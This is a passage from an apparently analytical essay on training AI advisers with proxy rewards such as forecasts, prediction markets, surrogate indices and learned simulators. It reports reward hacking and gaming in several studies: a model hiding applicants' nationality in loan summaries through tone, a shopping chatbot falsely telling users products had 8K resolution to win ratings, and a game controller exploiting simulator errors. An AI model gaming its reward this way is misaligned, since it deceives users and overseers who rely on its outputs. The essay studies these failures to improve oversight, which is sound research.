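Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts, but in a firm it often does. Managers who read that a launch will probably fail may cut its budget, and shops that hear it will succeed may order more stock. Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts.

Suppose the firm pays for advertising only when the forecast chance of success is at least 50%. The launch succeeds 70% of the time with advertising and 20% of the time without it, so a forecast of either 70% or 20% would be accurate. But the expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the 70% forecast and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the 20% forecast. A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore forecast 20%, which leads the firm not to advertise and makes the launch more likely to fail.

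If developers trained a language model on the firm's own launches, the model could learn to make such forecasts without anyone intending it. The adviser would then get low rewards for good plans, while the forecaster's record would look excellent. The developers could instead ask for a forecast conditional on the firm paying for the advertising regardless, but that forecast resolves only if the firm does pay.

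Traders can also change the result by acting outside the market. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) analyses a market in which two traders can each influence the event they are trading on. For example, a sales manager who has bet against a launch may know more about it than anyone else, but she can also make sure that it fails.

### Predicting a good plan and predicting a good figure

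The problems discussed so far come from forecasts that are wrong, dishonest or self-fulfilling, but a forecast can also cause reward hacking because it is accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with their loan task, where a model could hide the applicant's nationality in its summary. An overseer who doesn't trust her own judgement of the summaries might open a prediction market on how much reward each one will lead to. Some traders notice that a summary gives away the nationality. They correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, and they have no reason to tell the overseer why. She uses the price as her approval, so training reinforces that summary. She has rewarded the hack without understanding it, although nobody lied to her or made a bad forecast.

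Traders who missed the hidden signal would price both kinds of summary at about 0.4, the average score for decisions based on cash flow, so training would not favor summaries with the signal. Traders who noticed it would price summaries without the signal at about 0.4 and those with it at close to 1. The incentive to hide the nationality therefore appears only when the forecasters are good enough to recognize how much the signal raises the score.

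The same could happen with the launch. Suppose the manufacturer opens a market on the profit in the month-24 accounts, and the adviser recommends the generous reporting system. The supervisor sees nothing special in it. A trader who used to be an accountant sees that it will allow the firm to record unwanted stock as sales in month 20, and she buys. The price rises in month 1, so the adviser is rewarded for preparing the trick 19 months before carrying it out. A one-step optimisation horizon doesn't prevent this, because the reward in that step depends on the traders' forecasts of later profit.

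This complicates the collapse argument. The adviser's reward is still a belief, however good the traders are, but as beliefs about a flawed metric become more accurate, they give the adviser nearly the same incentives as the metric itself. An adviser trained on perfect forecasts of the recorded profit would learn the tricks that outcome-based training teaches, while one trained on the opinions of a supervisor who can't see those tricks would not, or at least not because its reward tracked the recorded profit.

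The prediction market in this example is hypothetical. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post objected to markets as overseers on similar grounds, arguing that traders might correctly guess that a model's steps will lead to whatever counts as a good outcome, even if no single person understands how. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that with a prediction market it is no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the strategy. This is a substantial concession, because MONA's main attraction is that it keeps a system to plans its overseer understands.

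The manufacturer could improve the market by asking traders whether an independent auditor will find in month 30 that the firm earned its profit honestly, instead of asking what profit it will record. Traders who expected the auditor to see through the reporting system would then have a reason to mark it down. But the market would be predicting a person's verdict, and any trick that the auditor was likely to miss would still raise the price.

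### What early measurements reveal about late results

The best evidence on forecasts of slow outcomes is about statistical indexes, because researchers can test these on old experiments by hiding the late results and trying to predict them.

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) used forecasts as proxies for long-term employment in a study of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. A randomised trial had followed the participants for nine years. The researchers set aside the long-term results from one location, Riverside, which had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group. They then took 13,725 people in three other locations, ignored who had been in the programme, and fitted a formula that predicted average employment over the nine years from background characteristics and the first few quarters of employment, earnings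 and welfare payments. Finally, they applied the formula to everybody in Riverside and compared the average predictions for the two groups.

The programme had actually raised the employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares the index with a naive forecast that assumes the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Naive forecast (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
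|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index estimated the programme's effect to within 0.3 points, seven and a half years before the full results were available. The naive forecast was nearly double the true effect because the effect faded over time, whereas the index allowed for some early jobs not lasting. But with only one quarter of data, the index missed most of the effect and did worse than the naive forecast. Six quarters is a sixth of the full nine years, and the same fraction of the manufacturer's launch would be four months. A similar index would shorten the adviser's delay considerably but not remove it.

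The method needs three assumptions. The first is that the groups in the experiment differ only by chance, which random assignment guarantees. The second, called surrogacy, is that the programme affects the late result only through the early measurements. The third, called comparability, is that early measurements predict late results the same way in the experiment as in the older records. A launch with a deep introductory discount could easily violate the last two. Early sales would look strong, but the customers might leave when the price went up, unlike customers in earlier launches.

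Surrogacy is a particularly awkward assumption because nobody can test it without long-run results from the experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that if it fails, and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. They therefore propose a library of indexes that have matched long-run results in several studies. This would help a firm whose launches resemble one another, but the library might soon stop applying to an adviser that keeps changing its strategy.

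Later tests have been less favourable. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried the method on nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical method they used to build it. They suspect that the early measurements missed some of the ways the programmes worked. Most relevant to the adviser, they saw no link between the size of this bias and how accurately the formula predicted outcomes in the data used to fit it, so a formula can accurately predict who will do well and still be poor at predicting what an intervention will change.

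An index can also err in the other direction. People with plenty of free time watch more videos this week and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, but persuading somebody to watch more this week doesn't give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how such a hidden common cause can make an index overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change increases early engagement but reduces later retention.

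*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2023) examined 1,098 changes to Netflix's personalisation algorithms, each tested on a random group of members. It used a surrogate index based on 14 days of data to predict each change's average effect over 63 days, then compared the conclusions with those from the full 63 days of data. It reports that the conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the changes predicted to have a clear benefit, 79% had one over 63 days, and none proved clearly harmful. The index correctly predicted 65% of all the changes that had a clear benefit.

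The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the changes had no clear effect over the full period, so always answering "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The paper also reports that the index showed no clear effect for about 86.5% of the changes. If both shares are right, the index and the full-period results must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of the changes, so agreement could be at most 92.5%, not 95%. The task was also fairly easy because the 14 early days made up 22% of the period that the index had to predict.

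Participants in the 2026 workshop also thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, but Sigerson and colleagues list some exceptions. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. The other common exceptions were pricing experiments and games that get more money out of players until they leave.

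Many of these cases trade something people notice slowly, such as quality or fair treatment, for something that shows up at once. They may be rare among the changes engineers propose, partly because engineers know that clickbait is bad for a service. Training a policy to raise the early figure does not discourage such trades unless the forecaster already penalises them. The rarity of reversals in ordinary experiments is therefore weak evidence that they would stay rare in the adviser's plans.

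### Training a policy on predicted results

Most of these studies judge changes that people had already chosen. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) instead uses an index to learn a policy, a rule for deciding which customers to target to increase revenue over 18 months. A policy learned from the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the firm's existing practice. A policy learned from an index that predicted 18-month revenue performed similarly to one learned from the real 18-month figures. However, Sigerson and colleagues point out that the test comparing those two policies had little statistical power, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

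This is encouraging for the manufacturer because the researchers optimised against the forecast and still got a useful policy. But that policy could only decide whom to target. Although it might choose the wrong customers, it couldn't invent an offer that made the index inaccurate. Spotify's podcast recommender, which learns from a prediction of 60-day listening, also only selects from shows that other people have made. The adviser, by contrast, writes its own plans. Spotify would face a problem closer to the manufacturer's if podcast producers learned which early listening patterns raised a show's predicted result and began designing their episodes around them.

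## Simulated outcomes as proxies

A forecaster can predict the profit for month 24 without describing the months in between, but a simulator has to generate them. The developers enter the firm's present situation and the adviser's recommendation, and the simulator produces the next month's sales, stock and complaints. The adviser, or a stand-in for it, then makes the next recommendation, and the process repeats until month 24. The developers then score the simulated firm and reward the adviser based on that score.

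A firm that handles ten real launches a month might simulate thousands overnight. It could also reset a simulated market to the moment before a decision and try both options, which a real market doesn't allow. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that learned simulators, which developers fit to records of what happened, can run faster than many traditional training environments.

### The model of the world and the score at the end

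Judgement enters a simulation through the model of the world and through the scoring of the final situation. The model includes assumptions about, for example, how many customers a price rise will drive away, and the scoring includes an assumption about what makes a launch good. Either can be wrong while the other is right. A simulator might correctly predict that disappointed customers will leave in month 25, but a score based on profit up to month 24 would not reflect their departure.

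*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a training system for customer-service agents that scores them without a judge. A database with programmed rules carries out the agent's actions, and the agent succeeds only if the final records match a target exactly. But a language model plays the customer, so the agent still trains on that model's simulation of customer behavior.

Developers can also use a judge to build the model of the world. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user by having a language model score how hard the simulated user's replies were to tell apart from a real person's. It did better than their baselines in human and automated evaluations. However, the manufacturer needs simulated customers who buy in realistic numbers, and a judge that reads only their messages might not notice that, as a group, they are too willing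 to pay.

### How small errors grow

A simulator that is slightly wrong about each month can be badly wrong about the whole launch. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002, limits how wrong it can be. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a standard version. The simulator and the real task must have the same situations, actions and discount factor γ. For every action in every situation, two conditions must hold:

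- The simulated reward is within ε_R of the real one.
- The probabilities of the possible next situations differ from the real ones by at most ε_P, adding up all the differences.

Then for any fixed policy, the simulated and real values differ by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ × ε_P × V_max / (2(1 − γ))

where V_max is the largest reward for one step divided by 1 − γ.

Suppose a launch can earn between nothing and $200,000 a month, and the simulator gets every reward right but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next situation. ε_P is 0.02 because it counts the 1% twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. With a monthly γ of 0.96, V_max is $0.2 million / 0.04 = $5 million, and the limit is 0.96 × 0.02 × $5 million / 0.08 = $1.2 million. An error of 1% a month can therefore distort the total by nearly a quarter of the most the launch could be worth.

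As γ rises, the limit soon becomes too loose to rule anything out. At 0.995, it is about twice the largest possible value. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traces this looseness to how older proofs handle the build-up of probability errors, and derives a limit that cannot be improved. Its main idea is that once a simulated launch has departed from the real one, it cannot depart from it again. The last column of the table applies this idea to the example.

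| Monthly γ | Most the launch could be worth | Limit on the error, standard lemma | Limit on the error, counting each departure once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | $5 million | $1.2 million | $0.97 million |
| 0.98 | $10 million | $4.9 million | $3.3 million |
| 0.995 | $40 million | $79.6 million | $26.6 million |

Researchers describe this growth differently. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it quadratic, because raising the discount factor from 0.96 to 0.98 doubles the effective length of the task and roughly quadruples the limit on the error. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it linear and says that linear growth is generally the best one can hope for. The difference comes from V_max, the most that a launch can earn. The error grows quadratically if V_max rises in proportion to the launch's length,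 and linearly if V_max is fixed.

The lemma's most demanding condition is that the error be small for every action in every situation. Developers can usually check a simulator only against situations in their records, and training may lead the adviser into situations outside them. For this case, the survey gives a second version of the lemma, with a separate term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the records. According to the survey, some researchers keep simulated rollouts to fewer than ten steps because of the quadratic growth. The manufacturer could do the same and use a value estimate for the remaining months, but the reward would then also include that estimate's errors.

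The *Note* suggests that the build-up of small errors is probably not the main problem in practice. If learned simulators met the lemma's condition, they would generate realistic situations most of the time, so their poor reputation probably comes from single steps that are already too inaccurate. *EnvSimBench* (2026) can check this for language models. It gives a model the exact current situation and the rules, asks for the result of one action, and compares the answer with what a working program produces. This separates mistakes about one step from mistakes about what happened earlier. But a market has no working program to compare against, and according to *EnvSimBench*, environments with unstated rules need separate validation.

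### Fireballs that disappear

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the classic example of a policy exploiting a learned simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program to play a level of *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 attempts by a player that moved at random and fitted neural networks to them. One of these networks predicted the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a tiny controller entirely inside this simulated game.

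In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting during some attempts. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller can easily end up in situations unlike those in the training records, where the simulator is wrong. Their controller also had access to the simulator's internal state, which they compare to seeing the game engine's memory.

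To remedy this, they made the simulator more random by raising a setting called the temperature. The table shows average scores after training at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the simulated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random scores about 210 in the real game, slightly more than the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the player did, so almost any policy would have earned a nearly perfect score in the simulator. The controller therefore didn't need to search for an error to exploit in the simulator used to judge it.

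At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score at the time, 820. Extra randomness in the simulated game makes a trick less reliable, but too much makes the game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber could see which temperature worked best by running each controller 100 times in the real game, which took no more than about a minute per attempt. The manufacturer would need two years to make the same comparison.

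### Language models as customers and environments

Researchers now use language models to simulate customers, websites and software tools, and similar problems have appeared. *LOGIGEN* compares an agent trained with a simulated customer at a temperature of 0.1 with one trained at 1.0. The agent with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards in training, and earned them sooner, but its performance on a separate benchmark deteriorated, while the other agent's did not. The paper's explanation is that an agent can learn phrases that draw extra hints or favourable replies from one particular model. A program checked the final database exactly, so the weakness must have been in the simulated customer, not the scoring. The benchmark also uses simulated customers, so the comparison doesn't show how either agent would perform with real people.

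*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, finds that the gap between simulation and reality is widest for simulated users. When ordinary chatbots play the user, agents look more capable than they are. The survey also warns of "coverage drift", in which a policy moves into situations the simulator was not built for. An adviser that invents new kinds of launch would constantly create such situations.

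There is also good evidence for simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that agents trained in a simulated environment did better than agents trained with a live search engine. Developers could add difficulties to the simulation that rarely occur in reality, which raised scores by 12.3 points on the MCPMark benchmark and 16.3 points on WideSearch. Even training in invented worlds improved performance on real searches, so an agent can apparently learn how to search from entirely fictional facts, as long as they are consistent.

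This is less encouraging for the launch than it looks. A simulated market with unrealistic sales figures could still teach the adviser to revise a plan when sales disappoint, but to choose between Germany and France, the adviser needs a simulator that is accurate about both. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also found that the benefits shrank when the starting situation wasn't described to the simulator in enough detail, and a manufacturer can rarely describe its competitors' plans because it doesn't know them.

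*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests whether a policy has learned something real or is only exploiting its simulator. A language model proposed strategies within systems of rules, and a simulator recorded which actions each strategy involved. Two people judged each of 64 records, and found the record reasonable in 79 of 92 judgements where the simulator had recorded some action and in all 36 where it had recorded none. The researchers also showed the policy model 441 pairs of its own plans, each with one successful plan and one unsuccessful, and asked which would score higher. The model couldn't reliably pick the successful plan, which the researchers take as evidence that it was not merely exploiting the simulator.

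The human checks are more convincing than the prediction test because training can reinforce a trick without making the policy able to identify it. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which had 1,088 parameters, learned to make simulated fireballs disappear but could not have answered a question about them.

### Simulated consequences for a human judge

A simulated outcome can also inform a judge instead of replacing one. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that learn from people's ratings of their advice. Someone who rates advice right after a conversation has to predict how it will turn out, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by making that person too optimistic. The paper proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the evaluator a simulated consequence before asking for the rating.

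In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers on three versions of a product. Only the chatbot had access to a table of the products' features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, decided whether to buy, and compared pairs of conversations to pick the service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it was not told how the purchase turned out before making this comparison. With "partial hindsight", it was first told whether the product met the shopper's requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training.

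A separate score measured the real benefit to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The table shows results for the chatbot Llama-2-7b, trained with a reward model fitted to the comparisons. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

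| Feedback during training | Shopper's satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that shoppers loved but that usually harmed them. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two of the models had it, although none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did. The hindsight-trained chatbot's average benefit of 0.18 is low, but above the 0 that a chatbot could achieve by persuading everyone to buy nothing.

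Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8b, on 200 people. At the end of the conversation, participants rated the two almost equally, giving the immediate-feedback version 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight version 3.69. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the immediate-feedback version and was 3.71 for the hindsight version. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the immediate-feedback version and 23% for the hindsight version. The purchases were imaginary, but the fact that participants didn't notice the difference at first is strong evidence that an early rating can miss misleading advice.

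The method worked even with the chatbot's own, less accurate model as the simulator. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's input never included the conversation, so nothing the chatbot said could change the simulator's errors. For example, the chatbot could affect which television the shopper bought, but not whether that television had 8K resolution.

A launch plan doesn't have this protection, because the simulator must take the adviser's plan as input to simulate it. Developers could pass on only the product, price and country, so that confident wording would not raise simulated sales. But the adviser could still search for a combination of the three whose sales the simulator overestimates.

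Liang and colleagues also prove that showing an evaluator enough future steps brings her choices arbitrarily close to those of someone who sees the whole future. The theorem covers only the error from stopping the simulation early, not the simulator's own errors, which by the simulation lemma can grow as the rollout gets longer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need more adaptive simulation.

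### Approval from a frozen decision-maker

In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that basing approval on simulated consequences brought back the hack that MONA had removed. The model being trained wrote a summary of the application. A frozen copy of the original model read only the summary and accepted or rejected the loan. The result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The model being trained received no reward from its own later steps, so the optimisation horizon was still a single step.

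The model can still signal nationality under this arrangement, even though it has no opportunity to agree on a code with its later self. An ordinary language model already responds to tone, and is more likely to reject an application after reading a gloomy summary. Because rejection was always correct for English applicants and acceptance for Welsh ones, the model quickly learned to signal nationality through tone again. Changing only the nationality on the applications again changed the decisions. When the reward was instead approval from a language model that rated the summary without seeing the decision, changing the nationality made little difference.

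The frozen copy only had to react to a gloomy summary as it usually would, without having learned that the tone conveyed nationality. The early hack under ordinary training, which needed little cooperation between the two steps, probably worked the same way.

### Why hindsight helped the shopper and not the lender

Both experiments used simulated consequences to score a single step, but the final scores had different faults. In the shop, the designers wanted a product that met the shopper's requirement, and the consequence shown to the evaluator was close to that. The early rating was faulty because the shopper didn't know the facts, and showing her the consequence corrected it.

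In the loan task, the final score was flawed because it rewarded decisions that matched biased data. A judge who knew less about that score was safer, as with the prediction-market traders who missed the hidden signal. Simulating the decision's outcome gave the model the information that the designers wanted it not to use. Simulated outcomes are therefore useful when developers trust the final score more than the judge's foresight, and harmful when the score rewards something developers would reject.

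Farquhar and colleagues give a similar explanation in their reply to *RLHS*. They classify the misleading advice as single-step reward hacking and say their own concern is hacks that take several steps, which hindsight can encourage. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it is safer to keep the judge's foresight and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight (methods that help people evaluate an AI system's work).

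The reply is persuasive about the shop, because an overseer with access to the table of features could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution without simulating anything. It is less persuasive about the launch, where no table shows which plan will sell. Better tools might help the supervisor find errors in the market research, but she would still have to guess how customers will respond, and the adviser could still influence that guess. Neither paper compares hindsight with scalable oversight, so only argument supports the claim that foresight will be safer.

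### A judge's errors with an outcome's incentives

Simulated outcomes support the collapse argument's claim that a proxy is a belief. The neural network wrongly simulated monsters that never shot, and the controller trained on that mistake just as an adviser would train on a supervisor's. The argument also concludes that such training is process-based, but the loan experiment shows why this doesn't follow in any sense that matters for safety. In that experiment, the model's reward came from playing out what its summary led to, and it learned a hack that approval based on the summary alone did not encourage.

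The manufacturer could run into both problems in one simulator. If the simulated shops never return unsold stock, the adviser may learn to send them far too much, a plan that would fail as soon as real shops sent it back. If the developers correct this and add realistic accounting rules, the adviser can then discover that the generous reporting system in month 1 makes a surplus shipment in month 20 look profitable, a trick that will also work in the real accounts. The more accurate simulator no longer has the kind of error that a judge makes, but it now has the kind of incentive that real profits create.

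Limiting the adviser to one step at a time might not help. Suppose a fixed copy of the adviser manages the rest of the simulated launch and tends to ship generously before the accounts close. The reporting system then raises the simulated profit because of that habit, and the adviser is rewarded for recommending the launch. This can happen even if the copy doesn't accurately predict what the adviser or a human manager would do in month 20, as long as it behaves in a way the adviser can use.

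## Correcting the proxy when the real outcome arrives

If a faulty simulator has taught the adviser to overstock the shops, the accounts for month 24 will show a loss, and the developers can then repair the simulator. The main reply to the collapse argument is that, although a proxy is only a belief, in outcome-based training it stands in for a result that eventually arrives and that developers can use to correct it, whereas a process-based supervisor may never find out that she was wrong.

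Whether the reply works for the launch depends on what the developers do with the profit figure and how much the adviser has changed by the time they get it.

### What a late profit figure can change

The developers can use the figure to refit the proxy. Suppose the forecasting model gave each of the first ten launches with a celebrity endorsement a 90% chance of success, and only one succeeded. Refitting the model will lower its forecasts for such plans, but the adviser will keep recommending celebrity endorsements until the developers retrain it on the new forecasts.

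Developers can also correct the policy directly, by rewarding or penalising the adviser for what it recommended two years ago. This is ordinary outcome-based training with a long delay, and it does not use the forecaster. It has little effect if the current adviser would never make that recommendation.

A third possibility is to replace the proxy with a different measure. If three-month sales don't predict profit, refitting the formula that uses them won't help much, and the firm may have to measure repeat orders instead. Somebody has to notice the problem and decide to switch, probably after seeing many disappointing launches.

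One of these corrections can succeed while another fails. A firm can have an accurate forecaster and an adviser that still behaves as it did before. If the accounts measure profit badly, refitting can also make the forecaster better at predicting reported profit rather than actual profit.

### Four conditions for correction

A real outcome will correct the proxy in time only if four conditions hold:

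- **The outcome arrives.** A firm that cancels a launch in month 5 never learns what it would have earned, and it learns nothing about plans that it rejected.
- **It concerns actions like those the adviser takes now.** Profits from products sold in shops may reveal little about a new plan to sell by subscription.
- **It reaches the proxy.** Someone has to compare the profit with the forecast and change the forecaster. A supervisor who has left the firm by month 24 learns nothing from the accounts. With a value estimate that learns from later estimates, a surprise may need many launches to work its way back to month 0.
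- **It does so before the adviser has exploited the proxy's errors.** An accurate forecaster in year three is no use to a firm that went bankrupt in year two.

When a computer can check an answer within seconds, training usually meets all four conditions without anyone planning for them. For the launch, the second and fourth conditions are the hardest to meet, and both get harder as the adviser learns faster.

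### Two years behind the adviser

With monthly retraining, the newest profit results always come from a policy 24 versions old. Suppose each month's version makes ten recommendations, starting with version 0 in month 0. By month 120 the firm has results for 970 launches, but the newest are from version 96.

Suppose the forecaster overrates celebrity plans, and training leads version 3 and every later version to put a celebrity in every plan. The first of these launches finish in month 27. By then the firm has started 240 more, or 24 months' worth. If each loses $500,000, the firm is already committed to losing $120 million on them when it sees the first bad result. The developers can then correct the forecaster and retrain the adviser, but training will start to favour whatever the corrected forecaster still overrates. If version 28 begins to exploit another such error, the first evidence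 will arrive in month 52.

If the firm retrained once every two years, the newest results would always be about the previous version. Results would lag by fewer versions but by just as many months, so a bad discovery would still affect 240 launches. The firm could reduce that to 24 by giving each new version one launch a month and leaving the other nine to an older version with a known record. But it would then learn about new versions from a tenth as many results, and would spend years relying mostly on an outdated adviser.

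Early sales figures would shorten the wait, as the surrogate index did for the job-training programme. But the developers would then be correcting one proxy with another, and they would still need data on real profits to tell when early sales had stopped predicting them.

### How far a policy can move before the proxy fails

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of how much a language model can optimise against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then trained language models on the proxies' scores and checked the answers with the gold model.

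They measured how far training had moved a language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and its starting version give to the same answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. At first, optimising the proxy raises the gold score. Later the log term grows large enough to bring it down again.

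The slope of this curve is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

where the gold score equals β times that distance. The score falls back to zero at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. For example, if α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the score peaks at about 2.2 when d is 7.4 and returns to zero when d is 20.1. Meanwhile, the proxy's own score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so developers who watch only the proxy have no sign that they have passed the peak.

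In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew at a fairly steady rate. If the launch adviser followed the same curve and moved 0.31 a month, it would reach the peak in month 24, as the first profits arrived. If it moved 0.84 a month, it would have lost all its gains by that month. The first profits would not show this, because they would come from version 0, which had not yet moved.

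Gao and colleagues also worked out what fresh labels should achieve. Suppose developers divide the total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

βd log k

With the constants above and a total distance of 14.8, training on a single proxy leaves the gold score at about 1.4, well below its peak. Replacing the proxy once, halfway through, raises the score to 4.4. In this calculation, correction helps a lot, as long as the new labels cover what the policy is doing at that moment.

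Even in theory, fresh labels don't fix every problem with a proxy. Gao and colleagues associate α partly with random noise, and in their formula α stays the same regardless of the number of rounds. For example, suppose true profits and forecasting errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of $1 million. A plan with a forecast $2 million above average can be expected to earn only $1 million above average, because half of its apparent advantage is likely to be forecasting error.

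The manufacturer may also have too few results to train a good forecaster. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Ten launches a month give 60 separate pairs a year, so collecting 2,000 would take 33 years. A formula with a few inputs would need far less data than a language model, but an adviser that can write anything into a plan would easily find things the formula ignores.

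More recent work looks more closely at how much additional labels are worth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model a policy that picks one answer after learning from M comparisons, with K as the most its KL divergence may reach. The average true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the answers' true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further doesn't raise this ceiling.

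If all past launches were relevant to every new one, p would be 1. The maximum gain would then be 3.1 standard deviations with one year's 60 pairs and 3.8 with ten years' 600 pairs, so waiting nine more years would raise the maximum by less than a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but gains clearly grow slowly. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy. The theory also assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance. Labels on the adviser's latest plans might be worth much more, but the manufacturer can't get those for two years.

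### A corrected forecaster and an uncorrected adviser

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeated correction works when developers actually train the policy. In each of four rounds, the researchers had the latest language model answer 1,000 prompts, used a gold reward model to label the better answer in each pair, and trained a new proxy and then a new policy.

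Correction helped a lot. With only one round, the gold score turned negative when training moved the policy very far, to a KL divergence of over 200. After four rounds it stayed positive at similar distances, as long as each new policy started from the original model. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones, so the manufacturer should keep old results even though they concern an old adviser. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

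The most important result for the launch is that when the researchers continued training the previous round's policy, it didn't recover from earlier over-optimisation. Its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Long training had made its answers less varied, and a corrected reward model can only reinforce better answers if the policy still produces some. Starting each round partway between the old starting point and the latest policy helped on average, but the runs that had gone most wrong still didn't recover.

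The manufacturer would face the same choice after discovering the problem with celebrities. It could keep the current adviser and hope that new forecasts change its behavior, or go back to the original adviser and train it again with a better forecaster. Wolf and colleagues found retraining the original more reliable, though it discards whatever else the adviser has learned.

### Step scores that outcomes correct within minutes

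The most successful examples of corrected proxies come from training language models to reason. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution. PRIME updates the scorer during training, using only whether the final answers are correct.

The scorer is a language model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains that a token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the scorer gives the token to the probability a fixed reference model gives it. If the scorer gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, apart from a scaling constant. The token scores add up to a total for the whole solution. Training the scorer pushes this total up when the final answer is correct and down when it is wrong, so no person has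 to grade the individual steps.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the scorer on the same batch of solutions that it uses to train the policy. It also includes each attempt's real outcome in the reward, minus the average outcome of the other attempts at the same problem. If two of four attempts are correct, each correct one gets 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, for its outcome, plus the rewards for its steps.

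Cui and colleagues report that the resulting model scored 15.1% higher on average across several reasoning benchmarks than the model before reinforcement learning. This shows that the whole method works, but not how much of the gain came from updating the scorer instead of freezing it. A scorer can also get the totals right while scoring individual steps wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* credits PRIME with making online updates practical but argues that such rewards still need to reflect the quality of individual steps more accurately.

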